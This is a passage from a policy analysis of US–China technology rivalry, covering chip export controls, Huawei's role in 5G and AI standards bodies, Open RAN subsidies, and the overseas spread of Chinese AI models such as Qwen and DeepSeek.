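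Washington had used these powers as a bargaining tool before. In April 2018 the Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying ZTE because the company had broken a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE depended so heavily on American chips that it stopped its main operations within weeks. President Trump then intervened, and in July the department lifted the ban after ZTE paid $1 billion and agreed to replace its leadership. China had little to threaten in return at the time, but by 2025 it had gained leverage by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that car and weapons makers around the world need and that mostly come from China.

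Putting DeepSeek on the Entity List would hurt it less than listing hurt Huawei. DeepSeek already needs a licence for the best American chips because its headquarters is in China. Listing it would also make ordinary servers and software harder for it to buy, and might scare off foreign partners. People could still download DeepSeek's models, because the list only restricts exports to the company. The Bureau listed Zhipu in January 2025, and 18 months later American testers found that the company's GLM-5.2 matched an American model only six months older. Zhipu might have done better without the listing, but it was clearly able to keep developing models.

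Cutting off CXMT's supply of American machines would probably do far more to limit the number of AI chips China can produce than listing any AI laboratory. AI chips need stacks of very fast memory, and three companies in South Korea and the United States dominate its production. The United States restricted sales of this memory to China in December 2024, and CXMT is China's best hope of making its own.

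### Beijing's limits on Nvidia

China has been restricting purchases of the same chips. After its regulator questioned Nvidia about alleged backdoors in the H20, the Financial Times reported in September 2025 that officials had told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip designed for China. Beijing later went further and barred foreign chips from state-funded data centres. When Washington allowed H200 sales in January 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese customs officers had been told not to let the chips in. Beijing then approved some purchases, but Nvidia told investors in late February that it had not yet earned any revenue from them.

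Beijing's security argument has some merit, since a country that relies on a rival's chips can suddenly lose its supply, as Huawei did. But the restrictions also give Chinese chipmakers customers who would have preferred Nvidia. Cambricon, one of Huawei's domestic competitors, increased its revenue more than fortyfold in the first half of 2025, to 2.9 billion yuan. Beijing can approve enough foreign chips to keep its AI companies competitive and reserve the rest of the market for domestic makers.

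The November rule helps Beijing with the second of these aims, because Chinese companies that can't rent Nvidia chips abroad have another reason to buy Huawei's. China's foreign ministry nevertheless called the rule economic coercion and promised "necessary measures", according to Kommersant's *США ограничат удаленный доступ Китая к ИИ-чипам* (2026).

### Whether the controls backfired

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called the export controls a failure that had encouraged Chinese competitors. Nvidia had billions of dollars in Chinese sales at stake, but the argument is worth taking seriously. Before 2019, Chinese phone and cloud companies had little reason to buy inferior domestic chips, and Chinese chip factories had little reason to try unproven domestic chipmaking equipment. Sanctions gave both a strong reason to buy domestic products, and engineers improve products much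 faster when they have real customers. In December 2025, Reuters reported that China was requiring chipmakers to buy at least half of the equipment for new production capacity from domestic suppliers.

Market figures fit this account. According to IDC data reported by Reuters, Chinese companies supplied about 41 percent of the roughly four million AI accelerator cards sold in China in 2025, with Huawei alone supplying about 812,000. Nvidia had 55 percent, but Huang had previously put its share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips at 95 percent.

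But China was already pursuing self-sufficiency. It set up a national chip investment fund of about 139 billion yuan in 2014, and a 2015 industrial plan set a target of producing 70 percent of its core components and materials in China by 2025. HiSilicon had been designing chips since 2004. China also expanded quickly in older types of chip, which the United States barely restricted, and came to dominate solar panels and batteries without a comparable export ban to provoke it. Beijing would very likely have supported its chipmakers anyway, though perhaps with less money, and customers might have been less willing to buy from them. The fund's third round, in 2024, was two and a half times the size of the first.

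Huawei's chips are the best evidence that the controls slowed China. Its late-2025 phone processor was made with a less dense process than its 2020 processor, and its AI chips are also well behind in total processing performance (TPP).

| AI chip | On sale | Approximate TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 2024 | 15,800 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2025 | 12,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2025 | 36,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 2026 | 8,000 |
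| Huawei Ascend 970 | Planned for late 2028 | 32,000 |

These figures are based on each chip's specifications and, for the two newest Ascend models, on the plan Huawei announced in September 2025. If the plan holds, Huawei's best chip in late 2028 will have less raw processing power than one Nvidia was selling in 2025. Huawei can compensate by linking more chips together. Its system of 384 910C chips outperforms Nvidia's 72-chip system from 2025, but uses roughly four times as much electricity. That is a reasonable trade for a country with plenty of electricity, provided it can make enough chips.

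Estimates of how many AI chips Huawei can make vary widely. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. IDC's count of Huawei's sales was four times as high. Kessler was estimating only new production, but Huawei also had a stock of TSMC components to draw on, and IDC may have counted weaker cards. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. Chris McGuire, a former American official who supports the controls, estimated in December 2025 that the total computing power of Huawei's output would be about 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 and 4 percent in 2026. On these figures, Huawei's output is growing, but more slowly than Nvidia's.

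Chinese developers have felt the shortage. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. A year later, the company tried and failed to train a model on Huawei's hardware. But DeepSeek became known for using chips very efficiently, and its V4 Pro was only about eight months behind the frontier. Developers who are short of chips can still produce good models, especially if they can rent chips abroad or learn from the answers of American models.

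The controls probably made China try harder to produce its own chips, and they also left it with fewer and worse chips for at least several years. Whether this was worthwhile for the United States depends on how much those years turn out to matter and on whether China eventually catches up. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet lithography machine. It had not yet made a working chip, and people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for that.

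Nobody can measure how much of this the controls caused, because we can't observe what would have happened if China had been free to buy every chip it wanted. Neither Nvidia's falling market share nor Huawei's output can settle the question, since both governments were restricting Nvidia's sales and part of Huawei's output came from Taiwanese components it should not have received. Chinese progress under leaky controls is also weak evidence of what strict ones would have done. Sales in countries where customers can choose freely between Nvidia and Huawei would be better evidence of whether Chinese chips have become competitive, but so far Huawei has few AI chips to spare for export.

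## Influence in standards bodies

American sanctions cut Huawei off from advanced chips but not from the meetings where engineers set the standards for mobile networks. A country that removes every Huawei base station still runs its 5G network on techniques that Huawei helped choose, and phone makers that sell there may owe the company royalties. Some Western officials feared that China would use these meetings to favour its own companies or build its political preferences into the technology, and they now have the same fear about the committees that write AI standards.

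### How 3GPP makes a 5G standard

A Korean phone can connect to a Swedish base station in Brazil because both makers follow the same specifications. These come from the 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), a partnership of seven standards organisations from Japan, China, Europe, the United States, South Korea and India. A company takes part by joining one of the seven. The technical survey *Channel Coding Toward 6G* (2024) calls the work "contribution-driven", meaning it depends on what members choose to submit.

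A new project needs the support of at least four members. Members then submit technical proposals, called contributions, to a working group, whose engineers debate them over a series of meetings. The group tries to reach consensus, which 3GPP (2025) defines as general agreement without sustained opposition from any important part of the industry concerned. If that fails, the chair can call a vote, and a proposal passes with 71 percent of the votes cast. The finished specifications have no legal standing until the regional organisations adopt them as standards (IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog, *ABI Research*, 2023).

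3GPP limits each corporate group to 16 votes, with no more than eight through any one regional organisation, to prevent a large company from packing a vote by enrolling its subsidiaries. The limit doesn't apply to separate companies that take instructions from the same government. The 71 percent threshold makes it harder for such a bloc to pass its own proposals, but a bloc with 30 percent of the votes can still stop a proposal.

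Companies spend heavily on this work partly because of patents. If a standard requires a patented technique, everyone who makes a compatible phone needs a licence. Members are supposed to declare any patents that might be essential, and the regional organisations encourage them to offer licences on fair and non-discriminatory terms. 5G patent licensing is worth about $15 billion a year, according to a LexisNexis estimate in the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Huawei, Qualcomm, Samsung, and Ericsson Leading Patent Race*.

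### Four measures of influence

Claims that China "dominates" 5G standards usually rest on one of four counts, which measure different things.

| Measure | Who led | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals submitted | Huawei, with 95,411 from 2016 to June 2024 | Effort and staff | Quality |
| Proposals approved | Huawei, with about 37,000 in the same period | Work that other members accepted | How much each proposal mattered |
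| Leadership posts | Ericsson, in a 2020 comparison | Experience, and some control over procedure | Whether chairs favour their employers |
| Declared patents | Huawei, with about 12 percent in a Chinese count from 2024 | Possible claims to royalties | Whether the standard needs the patents |

The figures for proposals come from ABI Research's *Top Three 5G 3GPP Contributors* (2024), which found that members approved 39 percent of Huawei's contributions and 37 percent of Ericsson's and Nokia's, or about 29,000 contributions for Ericsson and 20,000 for Nokia. A small correction to the text can count as much as a new radio technique in these totals. In an earlier Strategy Analytics study, described in *Huawei, Ericsson and Nokia lead in 5G contributions report* (Alleven, 2020), Huawei submitted the most proposals, Ericsson held the most chairs and Nokia had the highest approval rate.

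Patent counts are the least reliable measure of influence. Companies declare their own patents essential to a standard, and nobody at the standards body checks these claims, as the law firm Bird & Bird's *Who is leading 5G development* points out. When specialists do check, the share they find essential has not exceeded 50 percent for any generation of mobile technology, according to PA Consulting's *5G Standard Essential Patents Transparency* (2025).

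The four measures also don't show how few companies make most of the contributions. About 1 percent of 3GPP's members made more than half of the contributions to 5G, according to a PYMNTS column (2024).

### What Huawei won with polar codes

The best-known contest in 5G was over channel codes, which add extra bits to a message to help the receiver find and correct errors caused by radio noise. The simplest code sends every bit three times and the receiver takes the majority value, but this triples the length of the message. Modern codes correct many more errors with far fewer extra bits.

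In 2016, 3GPP had to choose codes for 5G. Qualcomm led support for low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes, an idea from the 1960s. Huawei backed polar codes, which the Turkish professor Erdal Arıkan had introduced in 2008. LG and NEC wanted to keep turbo codes, which 3G and 4G networks used.

The decisive meetings took place in Lisbon in October and Nevada in November. In Lisbon, Ericsson, LG, Sony and others argued in 3GPP's *WF on channel codes for NR eMBB data* (2016) that polar codes carried "significant risk" because nobody had used them in a commercial product. According to TechNode (2018), only Huawei voted to use polar codes alone for the data channel. Most Chinese manufacturers wanted a combination of polar and LDPC codes, and Lenovo voted for LDPC alone. Members chose LDPC for the data channel, and in Nevada they chose polar codes for the control channel, this time with Lenovo's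 support.

Huawei lost the data channel, which carries nearly all the traffic, including videos and web pages. But a phone can't use a 5G network without reading the short instructions on the control channels that tell it when and how to send and receive, so every 5G phone has to handle polar codes.

Huawei did not hold every patent on polar codes. UC San Diego patented its own researchers' work on them and licensed the patent to Samsung. Huawei's direct income from polar codes was probably modest, since it said that licensing all its patents earned $560 million in 2022, less than 1 percent of its revenue. Huawei's win has lasted, however. 3GPP's *FL summary #2 for AI 11.4.1 on Control Channel Coding* (2025) shows that engineers planning 6G in August 2025 were using LDPC and polar codes as their starting point.

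In May 2018, Chinese internet users discovered the vote and accused Lenovo of disloyalty. Lenovo's founder, Liu Chuanzhi, replied that the company had chosen polar codes in the later vote after considering China's industrial development, although it had done little technical work on them. He and Huawei's founder agreed that Chinese companies should be united. A Lenovo vice president gave a more commercial account, in which the two companies discussed their differences between meetings and the industry reached a compromise (China Policy's *global 5G standards*). National loyalty influenced at least one vote, but most Chinese companies had not supported Huawei's first choice.

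### State direction and commercial strength

The Chinese government openly tries to increase its companies' influence. It subsidises standards bodies and rewards companies for working on patents and standards, according to Clingendael's *China's rise as a standards power*. *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards* (Sheehan and Feldgoise, 2023) reports that companies receive money for each proposal they submit to an international body. This produces many weak proposals, which is another reason not to measure power by counting them. Funding experienced engineers probably helps more, since whoever writes the first good draft often shapes the final standard.

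There is less evidence that Beijing tells companies how to vote. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese participants in two telecom meetings had been told to support Huawei's proposal. Sheehan and Feldgoise looked for similar cases in submissions to the US government from 15 American private-sector organisations, mostly industry associations. One organisation described undue Chinese influence, and two others said it was a concern. They tentatively concluded that manipulation was not widespread, but noted that companies might keep quiet for fear of retaliation in China or an overreaction in Washington.

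Meeting attendance data also suggest that Huawei's influence comes mostly from its size and effort. Baron and Kanevskaia studied 3GPP and two other bodies in *Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization* (2023). Huawei sent more people to all three than any other company. It also held a disproportionate share of working group chairs, but so did other large companies. The Chinese share of chairs was well below the Chinese share of attendees, and most attendees still came from Western countries. Huawei had also hired far more people with standards experience than any competitor.

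Commercial strength and state support are hard to separate when the state funds part of a company's strength, but they call for different responses. A government can respond with stricter rules when companies vote on another state's instructions. If a competitor is well staffed, the government can respond only by helping its own companies send more and better engineers.

### Why New IP stalled

Huawei had less success at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency whose main members are governments. In September 2019 Huawei proposed replacing the Internet Protocol, the rules computers use to address and deliver data, with a design called New IP. Chinese state-owned carriers and the industry ministry supported the plan. Huawei said the existing protocol could not guarantee the delivery times that holographic calls or remote surgery would need. In March 2020 the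 Financial Times reported that the design included a command that would let the network cut off a particular address.

Engineers at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the informal body that maintains the existing protocol, replied that it did not need replacing because they could keep improving it. Western governments objected to moving the work from an expert body to one where governments make the decisions. The ITU's committees rely on consensus, so these objections stopped New IP from becoming a standard.

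ITU approval of New IP would not have forced anyone to use it. The cybersecurity consultancy OXIL describes the proposals as a "non-interoperable set of protocols", so networks that adopted them would have needed extra equipment to communicate with the rest of the internet. Few companies would pay for that without a compelling reason. But Baron and Kanevskaia note that some African and Asian countries turn ITU standards into national policy, so a New IP standard could still have helped Huawei sell equipment there. The proposal deserved the opposition it met, even though it was unlikely to replace the internet.

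### How the Entity List kept American firms away

US sanctions discouraged American companies from attending standards meetings while the US government was warning about China's influence over standards. Under US export rules, telling a foreign company about controlled technology can count as an export. After the US government added Huawei to the Entity List in May 2019, an American engineer who answered a Huawei engineer's question at a standards meeting might therefore have needed a licence.

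The Commerce Department saw part of the problem and within a week issued a temporary licence that allowed work with Huawei on 5G standards. It removed that permission in August because it thought existing rules were sufficient. It published and later withdrew guidance explaining this. For a short time that year, 3GPP chairs had to read out a statement about complying with American export rules.

In June 2020 the US Commerce Department let companies share certain low-level technology with Huawei for standards work without a licence. Most commenters said this had not ended the uncertainty, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Authorization of Certain “Items” to Entities on the Entity List* (2022). The exemption left out software and covered only Huawei and its affiliates, so a meeting that included any other listed company could still be risky.

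The September 2022 rule extended the exemption to every company on the Entity List and to software and some encryption technology. Participants must intend to publish the resulting standard, and private conversations unrelated to standards work still need a licence. Gesmer Updegrove, a law firm that had asked for the change, welcomed it in *Dept. of Commerce Gives Industry What It Asked For Regarding Entity List* (2022). The Commerce Department loosened its rules again in July 2024, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Issues New Rule to Remove Export Control Barriers for Standards-Setting Activities* (2024).

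The main fix to the export controls took 40 months. CSIS's *Commerce Eases Export Controls on Standards-Setting Activities* says that some American firms limited their participation or stayed away out of caution, though nobody has measured how much influence they lost. The 2022 rule also matters for AI because Chinese AI companies on the Entity List, such as SenseTime and iFlytek, work on standards too.

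The American government is taking a more active part in standards. In July 2026 it and 24 other governments launched a partnership to coordinate their 6G policies before a world radio conference in Shanghai in 2027, according to Guancha's *美国拉24国搞6G“小圈子”抱团围堵，中国手握这张牌* (2026), which cites Politico. The partnership can't write 6G specifications, which are still the job of 3GPP and the ITU, as IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *How NTIA “Call to Action for 6G Leadership and Security” might influence* points out. The think tank ITIF (2021) warned that more government coordination could encourage further unfair tactics by China or drive it towards separate standards. Shared security requirements seem reasonable, but if these governments start telling companies how to vote, they will find it harder to object when Beijing does the same.

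### The committees that write AI standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have run a joint committee on AI since 2018. The American National Standards Institute provided its secretariat, and its first chair, Wael Diab, worked for Huawei. The committee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI work. Auditors can certify that a company meets the standard, but they check the company's procedures, not whether a particular model has hidden functions.

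In November 2026 China's market regulator said that the country had led the development of 78 international AI standards, according to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026). Of these, 29 cover general subjects such as data and security, and 49 apply to particular sectors such as smart cities. China has also registered nearly 400 experts in ISO and IEC work on AI, according to People's Daily's *中国牵头的AI标准，海外用起来了吗？* (2026).

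These figures are less impressive than they sound. Some of the projects People's Daily describes are only approved proposals, and several finished ones concern subjects like water management. Each country has one vote on a draft standard no matter how many experts it sends, though the experts can shape the text before the vote. China has proposed a standard for protecting AI services against attacks such as hidden instructions and leaks between customers, which would be useful regardless of which country wrote it.

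Other proposals are more political. People's Daily reports that several standards for AI that recognises emotions have reached the final draft stage, and presents them as a way to make customer service and household robots more trustworthy. The EU's AI Act bans emotion recognition at work and in schools, except for medical and safety uses. An international standard can help companies build these systems, but it does not make the banned uses legal in the EU.

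European standards matter more than most because the AI Act gives them legal weight. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for high-risk AI systems. Once the Commission publishes a reference to such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. Companies can comply in other ways, but they must then show on their own that they meet the requirements. Work on the standards fell behind schedule, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were not ready.

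The EU had already limited foreign companies' influence over standards of this kind. Since 2023, only national standards bodies may make the main decisions on standards the Commission requests. Companies such as Huawei and Microsoft can still contribute expertise, but they can't outvote European countries.

Chinese officials say that European bodies have adopted a Chinese-led standard on data quality as an important reference for checking compliance with AI rules. *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准* (Fu, 2026) repeats the claim but does not name the bodies. Being used as a reference does not necessarily give the standard legal weight under the AI Act.

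The ITU has also worked on AI, and Huawei employees have chaired some of its groups. Chinese companies' leading role in setting international facial recognition standards caused particular unease. As with New IP, the effect is likely to be greatest in countries that turn ITU standards into policy.

### Standards that spread by use

Many of the technical conventions that AI developers rely on never went through a formal committee. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common way for AI models to connect to other software and data sources. OpenAI adopted it in March 2025, Google said in April that it would follow, and Alibaba and Baidu supported it too. A formal standard, by contrast, often takes 18 months to three years to develop. OpenAI's API format, which DeepSeek copied, spread in a similar way to the protocol.

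Phones and base stations need formal standards because their makers must agree before they build millions of devices that are hard to change. AI software is much easier to adapt. If two programs use different formats, a programmer can often write a converter in a day, so a company gains little by getting a committee to adopt its format. The company would also earn fewer royalties, since developers usually make these formats free for anyone to use.

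Fast adoption can weaken security. The first version of the Model Context Protocol had no standard way for an online service to check who was connecting to it. Anthropic added one four months later, when many developers were already using the protocol. A standards committee would have been slower but might have noticed the gap.

With a convention like Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, the people who approve changes to the software have more influence than any standards delegate. Anthropic gave up sole control in December 2025 by transferring the protocol to a new foundation within the Linux Foundation, an American non-profit that manages shared software. Chinese companies can take part in such projects despite sanctions, because American export rules mostly don't cover published software. Huawei joined the foundation that manages PyTorch, the most widely used software for building AI models,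 in 2023.

A government that counted only seats on standards committees would miss the considerable influence a company can gain without a formal standard. No committee approved Nvidia's CUDA, and Nvidia alone controls it, but it ties customers to Nvidia's chips far more tightly than polar codes tie anyone to Huawei. Chinese developers could gain similar influence if enough people build on their open-weight models.

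Formal standards still matter where a law or public contract refers to them, as in Europe. They also matter where hardware from different makers has to work together, as with the connections between AI chips. Nvidia has its own system for these connections, a group of mostly American companies published a shared alternative called UALink in April 2025, and Huawei opened the specifications of its own system that September. A data centre can't quickly switch between these systems, so its choice will limit which chips it can buy later.

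## Paying for alternative suppliers

A shared standard lets operators combine equipment from different makers, but only if there are several to buy from, and a ban removes one. In July 2019 the British parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee counted three companies that could supply the country's 5G networks: Nokia, Ericsson and Huawei. A year later ministers banned Huawei, and the UK government called its reliance on the other two "an intolerable resilience risk". Governments have since spent public money on creating new suppliers of radio equipment, and the United States is now trying to give other countries an alternative to Chinese AI.

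### Fewer sellers after a ban

Relying on two suppliers is risky even if both are honest. In 2021 a faulty Ericsson software update caused a widespread outage at Rogers, a Canadian mobile operator. The parliamentary committee also pointed out that competition for orders pushes vendors to improve their security, so a ban meant to make networks safer can reduce that pressure on the remaining vendors.

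Economists often measure market concentration by squaring each supplier's percentage share and adding the squares. Three equal suppliers score about 3,300, and two score 5,000. By 2025, five of the six regions that the research firm Dell'Oro tracks scored above 2,500, which counts as highly concentrated, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Omdia on resurgence of Huawei* (2025). In the first half of 2026, Huawei, Ericsson, Nokia, ZTE and Samsung received 96 percent of the world's spending on radio access networks (Dell'Oro Group (2026)).

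| Market | Earlier shares | Later shares |
|---|---|---|
| All telecom equipment, worldwide | 2018: Huawei 29%, Nokia 17%, Ericsson 13%, ZTE 8% | 2024: Huawei about 31% |
| All telecom equipment, outside China | 2021: Ericsson and Nokia 20% each, Huawei 18% | 2024: Huawei 20–21%, Ericsson about 18%, Nokia in between |
| Radio equipment, outside China | 2020: Ericsson 35–40%, Nokia 25–30% | 2025: Ericsson first, Huawei second, Nokia third |
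| Radio equipment, inside China | Late 2019: Huawei and ZTE over 90% of 5G sales | Early 2025: Huawei alone over 60% |

Most of these figures are Dell'Oro estimates reported in Capacity, Converge Digest (2021), China Daily's *Huawei remains top global player in telecom equipment* and Signal Integrity Journal's *Worldwide telecom equipment down 11 percent in 2024*. The Chinese figures come from Light Reading's *Huawei, ZTE continue their advance under US fire* and IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Dell’Oro Group*. The 2025 ranking comes from another research firm, Omdia, and appeared in TelecomTV's *RAN market stabilises at $35bn* (2026). The comparison outside China starts after the first bans but before most European operators had removed much equipment.

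Huawei lost access to entire countries but still gained about three percentage points of the world market after the American restrictions began, according to RCR Wireless News' *Telecom equipment market rebounds* (2025). It did so by selling more where it could still compete. Its share of telecom equipment outside North America reached a record 41 percent in 2025, though that figure includes its large home market (Signal Integrity Journal's *Cloud providers boost total telecom in 2025* (2026)). Ericsson had more than 60 percent of North American radio sales in early 2025, making it about as dominant there as Huawei was in China.

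DCMS's *UK Telecoms Supply Chain Review Report* (2019) estimated that Huawei supplied about 35 percent of Britain's 4G sites in 2018. Ericsson has since become the country's largest supplier of 5G radio equipment. The Telecoms Supply Chain Diversification Advisory Council (2024) was particularly worried that Ericsson had also become so prominent in the core network, the part Britain had guarded most carefully against Huawei. In the UK government's *Telecoms Supply Chain Diversification Advisory Council Report Government response* (2025), ministers accepted that removing Huawei had made the concentration of supply worse.

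The bans did not make the remaining vendors rich. Worldwide spending on radio equipment fell from $45 billion in 2022 to $35 billion in 2024. Ericsson's chief executive, Börje Ekholm, told analysts in July 2025 that he no longer saw replacing high-risk vendors in Europe as an opportunity.

### Splitting up the base station

The American and British governments hoped that Open RAN would bring in new suppliers. In a base station, a radio unit near the antenna turns radio waves into digital signals and back. Computers decode those signals, decide when each phone transmits, and pass the traffic on to the core network. 3GPP's standards traditionally left the link between them to the vendor, so an operator that bought one company's radios usually had to buy its computers and software too.

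In 2018 AT&T, Deutsche Telekom, China Mobile and other operators founded the O-RAN Alliance to write open specifications for these internal links. An operator could then buy radios from one company, software from another and ordinary servers from a third. A start-up could enter the market with one good product instead of spending billions to develop a whole network.

In 2022 Congress provided $1.5 billion over ten years for a fund to develop open networks. Britain spent £250 million on its own programme, and all four mobile operators endorsed the government's ambition for open equipment to carry 35 percent of network traffic by 2030.

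The British programme produced working technology. Its laboratory tested 22 combinations of equipment from 20 vendors, and its projects moved their products up an average of two steps on the nine-step scale of technology readiness. But operators were full partners in only 14 of the 34 projects, and the government conceded in 2025 that moving from trials to large public networks was still the main challenge. Vodafone had begun one such network in Britain in 2021, with Samsung as its main supplier of radios.

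American companies did worse. Mavenir, probably the best American hope for Open RAN, stopped making radio units in 2025 as part of a debt restructuring. Dish had built a new national network with open equipment, but in August 2025 its parent company agreed to sell much of its spectrum to AT&T and began shutting the network down.

### AT&T chooses Ericsson

The biggest Open RAN contract went to a company that was already dominant. In December 2023, AT&T announced that it would spend up to $14 billion on a new radio network with Ericsson as the main supplier, and planned to send 70 percent of its traffic through equipment capable of Open RAN by late 2026. The deal increased Ericsson's market share and reduced Nokia's American business, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Omdia* (2025), which calls it a "(non) OpenRAN contract".

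That jibe is slightly unfair, because equipment with open links should be easier to replace if Ericsson's supplies fail, and AT&T can add other vendors later. But open equipment creates competition only if operators buy from several companies. Analysts cited by the British government expected Open RAN to account for 26 percent of radio spending by 2028, while Dell'Oro expects networks that mix vendors to stay below 10 percent until at least 2029. Britain could therefore come close to its 35 percent ambition while buying almost everything from Ericsson and Nokia.

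Operators have good reasons to prefer a single supplier. If calls drop in a network that mixes vendors, the radio maker can blame the software company, which can blame the server maker. The operator has to find the fault itself or pay an integrator to do it, and the Advisory Council warned that integrators could become the next bottleneck. British operators also have to show that the combined system meets the security duties imposed in 2021. Rival versions of the specification for connecting radios add to the work.

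New suppliers also need large sales to pay for their research. Huawei spent about 180 billion yuan on research and development in 2024, more than 70 times the cost of Britain's entire programme, although Huawei's figure includes phones and chips. Britain accounts for only about 2 percent of the big vendors' mobile revenue, so even a generous British subsidy was unlikely to change what they or their competitors built.

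The bans also came too early for the new suppliers. Removal deadlines made British operators order large amounts of equipment while Open RAN was still immature, so they bought from Nokia and Ericsson. The Advisory Council expects most of these operators to make few large purchases for several years, which would leave little demand for the alternatives once they are ready. A government planning to exclude an AI supplier could avoid this by funding and testing replacements first, if it can safely wait.

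### Why Huawei kept winning in poorer countries

Open RAN requires an operator to do more of the engineering itself, whereas Huawei offered poorer countries a single contract under which it would design the network, install it, train the staff and often help run it. A Chinese state bank could lend the customer the money to pay Huawei, repayable over many years. China Development Bank offered Huawei's customers $10 billion in credit in 2004 and $30 billion in 2009. According to Sharma, a Samsung executive told British lawmakers that no profit-seeking company could match the prices this financing made possible.

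Besides having access to cheap credit, Huawei benefited from its research spending and wide product range, according to Dell'Oro. It ranks first in all six equipment categories that Dell'Oro tracks. Huawei was early to develop antenna systems that serve many phones at once, and it brought a more efficient type of power amplifier to market before Ericsson and Nokia. A government that offered operators better financing than Huawei's bankers would still have needed a product that operators wanted.

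American diplomats mostly offered warnings. Krejsa, Costello and Benich (2026), in *America Lost the 5G Race*, describe officials who arrived after countries had installed Chinese equipment, sounded like salesmen for Western vendors and seemed to demand that each country choose a side. Two of the three worked on technology security in the Biden and first Trump administrations, so they are partly criticizing their own side. A ministry might well have believed the warnings and still bought from Huawei, because it needed a network and had no affordable alternative.

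Ethiopia's 2006 agreement with ZTE came with $1.5 billion of Chinese credit. Western lenders would have expected Ethiopia to open its telecom market to competition, but the Chinese loan had no such condition, and the government kept its monopoly. Sharma argues that Ethiopia took the loan to preserve its independence from the West. It got the network quickly, but every later upgrade had to work with ZTE's equipment, and ZTE knew how expensive that equipment would be to replace.

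When Ethiopia's government split the next expansion between ZTE and Huawei in 2013, with contracts of about $800 million each, it regained some bargaining power over price and quality. But this gave it no more protection against pressure from Beijing, since both companies were Chinese and relied on Chinese state credit. The original deal was still defensible, because without it millions of Ethiopians might have waited years longer for a phone, and a government can renegotiate a bad contract more easily than it can make up for that delay.

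### What surrounds the free model

Sharma believes China is repeating this strategy with AI. She accepts that the comparison fails for the model weights, but thinks it holds for the chips, cloud services, training and finance around them. Telecom buyers got almost free credit for expensive equipment, whereas in AI the company gives the model away and earns its money on everything else.

Alibaba gives away its Qwen models partly to attract customers to its cloud business, which is investing roughly $17 billion a year in infrastructure. Moonshot AI's revenue from running its models for customers reportedly tripled after it released Kimi K3. Huawei launched an Arabic language model together with a cloud region in Egypt, and has promised to train 150,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa and 300,000 in Pakistan. Zhipu offers "sovereign AI agents" to governments in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's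 programme of foreign infrastructure investment.

Sharma acknowledges that American companies also give some products away to sell others. She thinks the difference is that Chinese firms' earnings support state-backed chips and data centres as part of a national strategy. That matters if a customer fears pressure from Beijing, but it has little to do with how hard it is to switch suppliers. A hospital whose software runs only on one company's cloud is equally stuck whether the company's profits go to shareholders or to a state plan.

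The Washington Examiner's *The TikTok playbook is now China's AI strategy* argues that the better comparison is TikTok, which became popular without first winning over telecom operators or governments. The TikTok comparison fits a programmer in Nairobi who downloads Qwen because it is good and free. Sharma's fits better when a ministry signs a single contract for servers, software and training, which can last as long as a telecom deal.

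### How far Chinese models have spread

Fedasiuk (2026), in *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks*, writes that Chinese models went from 1 percent of global AI workloads in late 2024 to 30 percent a year later. This overstates their growth. The numbers closely match a December 2025 study of OpenRouter, a service programmers use to send requests to many models. Chinese open-weight models reached nearly 30 percent of its traffic in some weeks but averaged about 13 percent over the year. OpenRouter also attracts people who like to compare models, and its figures leave out the hundreds of millions who use ChatGPT directly.

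Fedasiuk's other main figure is 700 million downloads of Qwen models. One company may download the same file hundreds of times as it starts new servers, and many people download a model and never use it. The total is good evidence that programmers are interested in Qwen, but a poor measure of how many organisations depend on it.

Even the inflated figures suggest that customers are not yet tied to Chinese models. Huawei gained about two percentage points of the telecom equipment market a year in the five years before 2018, and operators then kept the equipment for a decade or more. If a group of models can gain 13 points or more in a year, its customers must find it easy to switch, and they can switch away again. Singapore's national AI programme, for example, chose Qwen as the basis for a regional language model after building earlier versions on models from Meta and Google.

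Adopting Chinese weights also doesn't require buying Chinese chips or cloud services. A company in Jakarta can run Qwen on Nvidia chips in an Amazon data centre, and most of its money will then go to American firms. Huawei has few AI chips to spare for export, so it can't yet offer many countries a complete Chinese system. Sharma's argument is therefore strongest as a forecast. It would start to come true if governments bought Chinese chips and cloud services along with the models, and if customers stopped switching between Chinese and American models.

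### Malaysia's short-lived announcement

Malaysia came close to buying a system that combined Huawei's Ascend AI chips with a DeepSeek model. On 19 May 2025 its deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, said the country would be the first to run the chips on a national scale. Bloomberg reported that the plan involved 3,000 of them by 2026. Six days before Teo's announcement, the US Commerce Department had warned that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world could violate American export controls.

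David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, publicly cited the announcement as proof that a complete Chinese system had arrived. Within a day, Teo's office retracted her remarks about Huawei. Malaysia's trade ministry then said private companies had developed the project without the government's endorsement, and Huawei told Bloomberg it had not sold any Ascend chips in Malaysia.

The episode is weak evidence that Chinese AI systems are spreading, because it's unclear how much of this system existed. It is better evidence of American influence, since Malaysia's fast-growing data centre industry depended on access to Nvidia chips. DeepSeek's model attracted much less concern than the Huawei chips, although it was the part Washington could do least to stop, because anyone can download it.

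### What the United States offers instead

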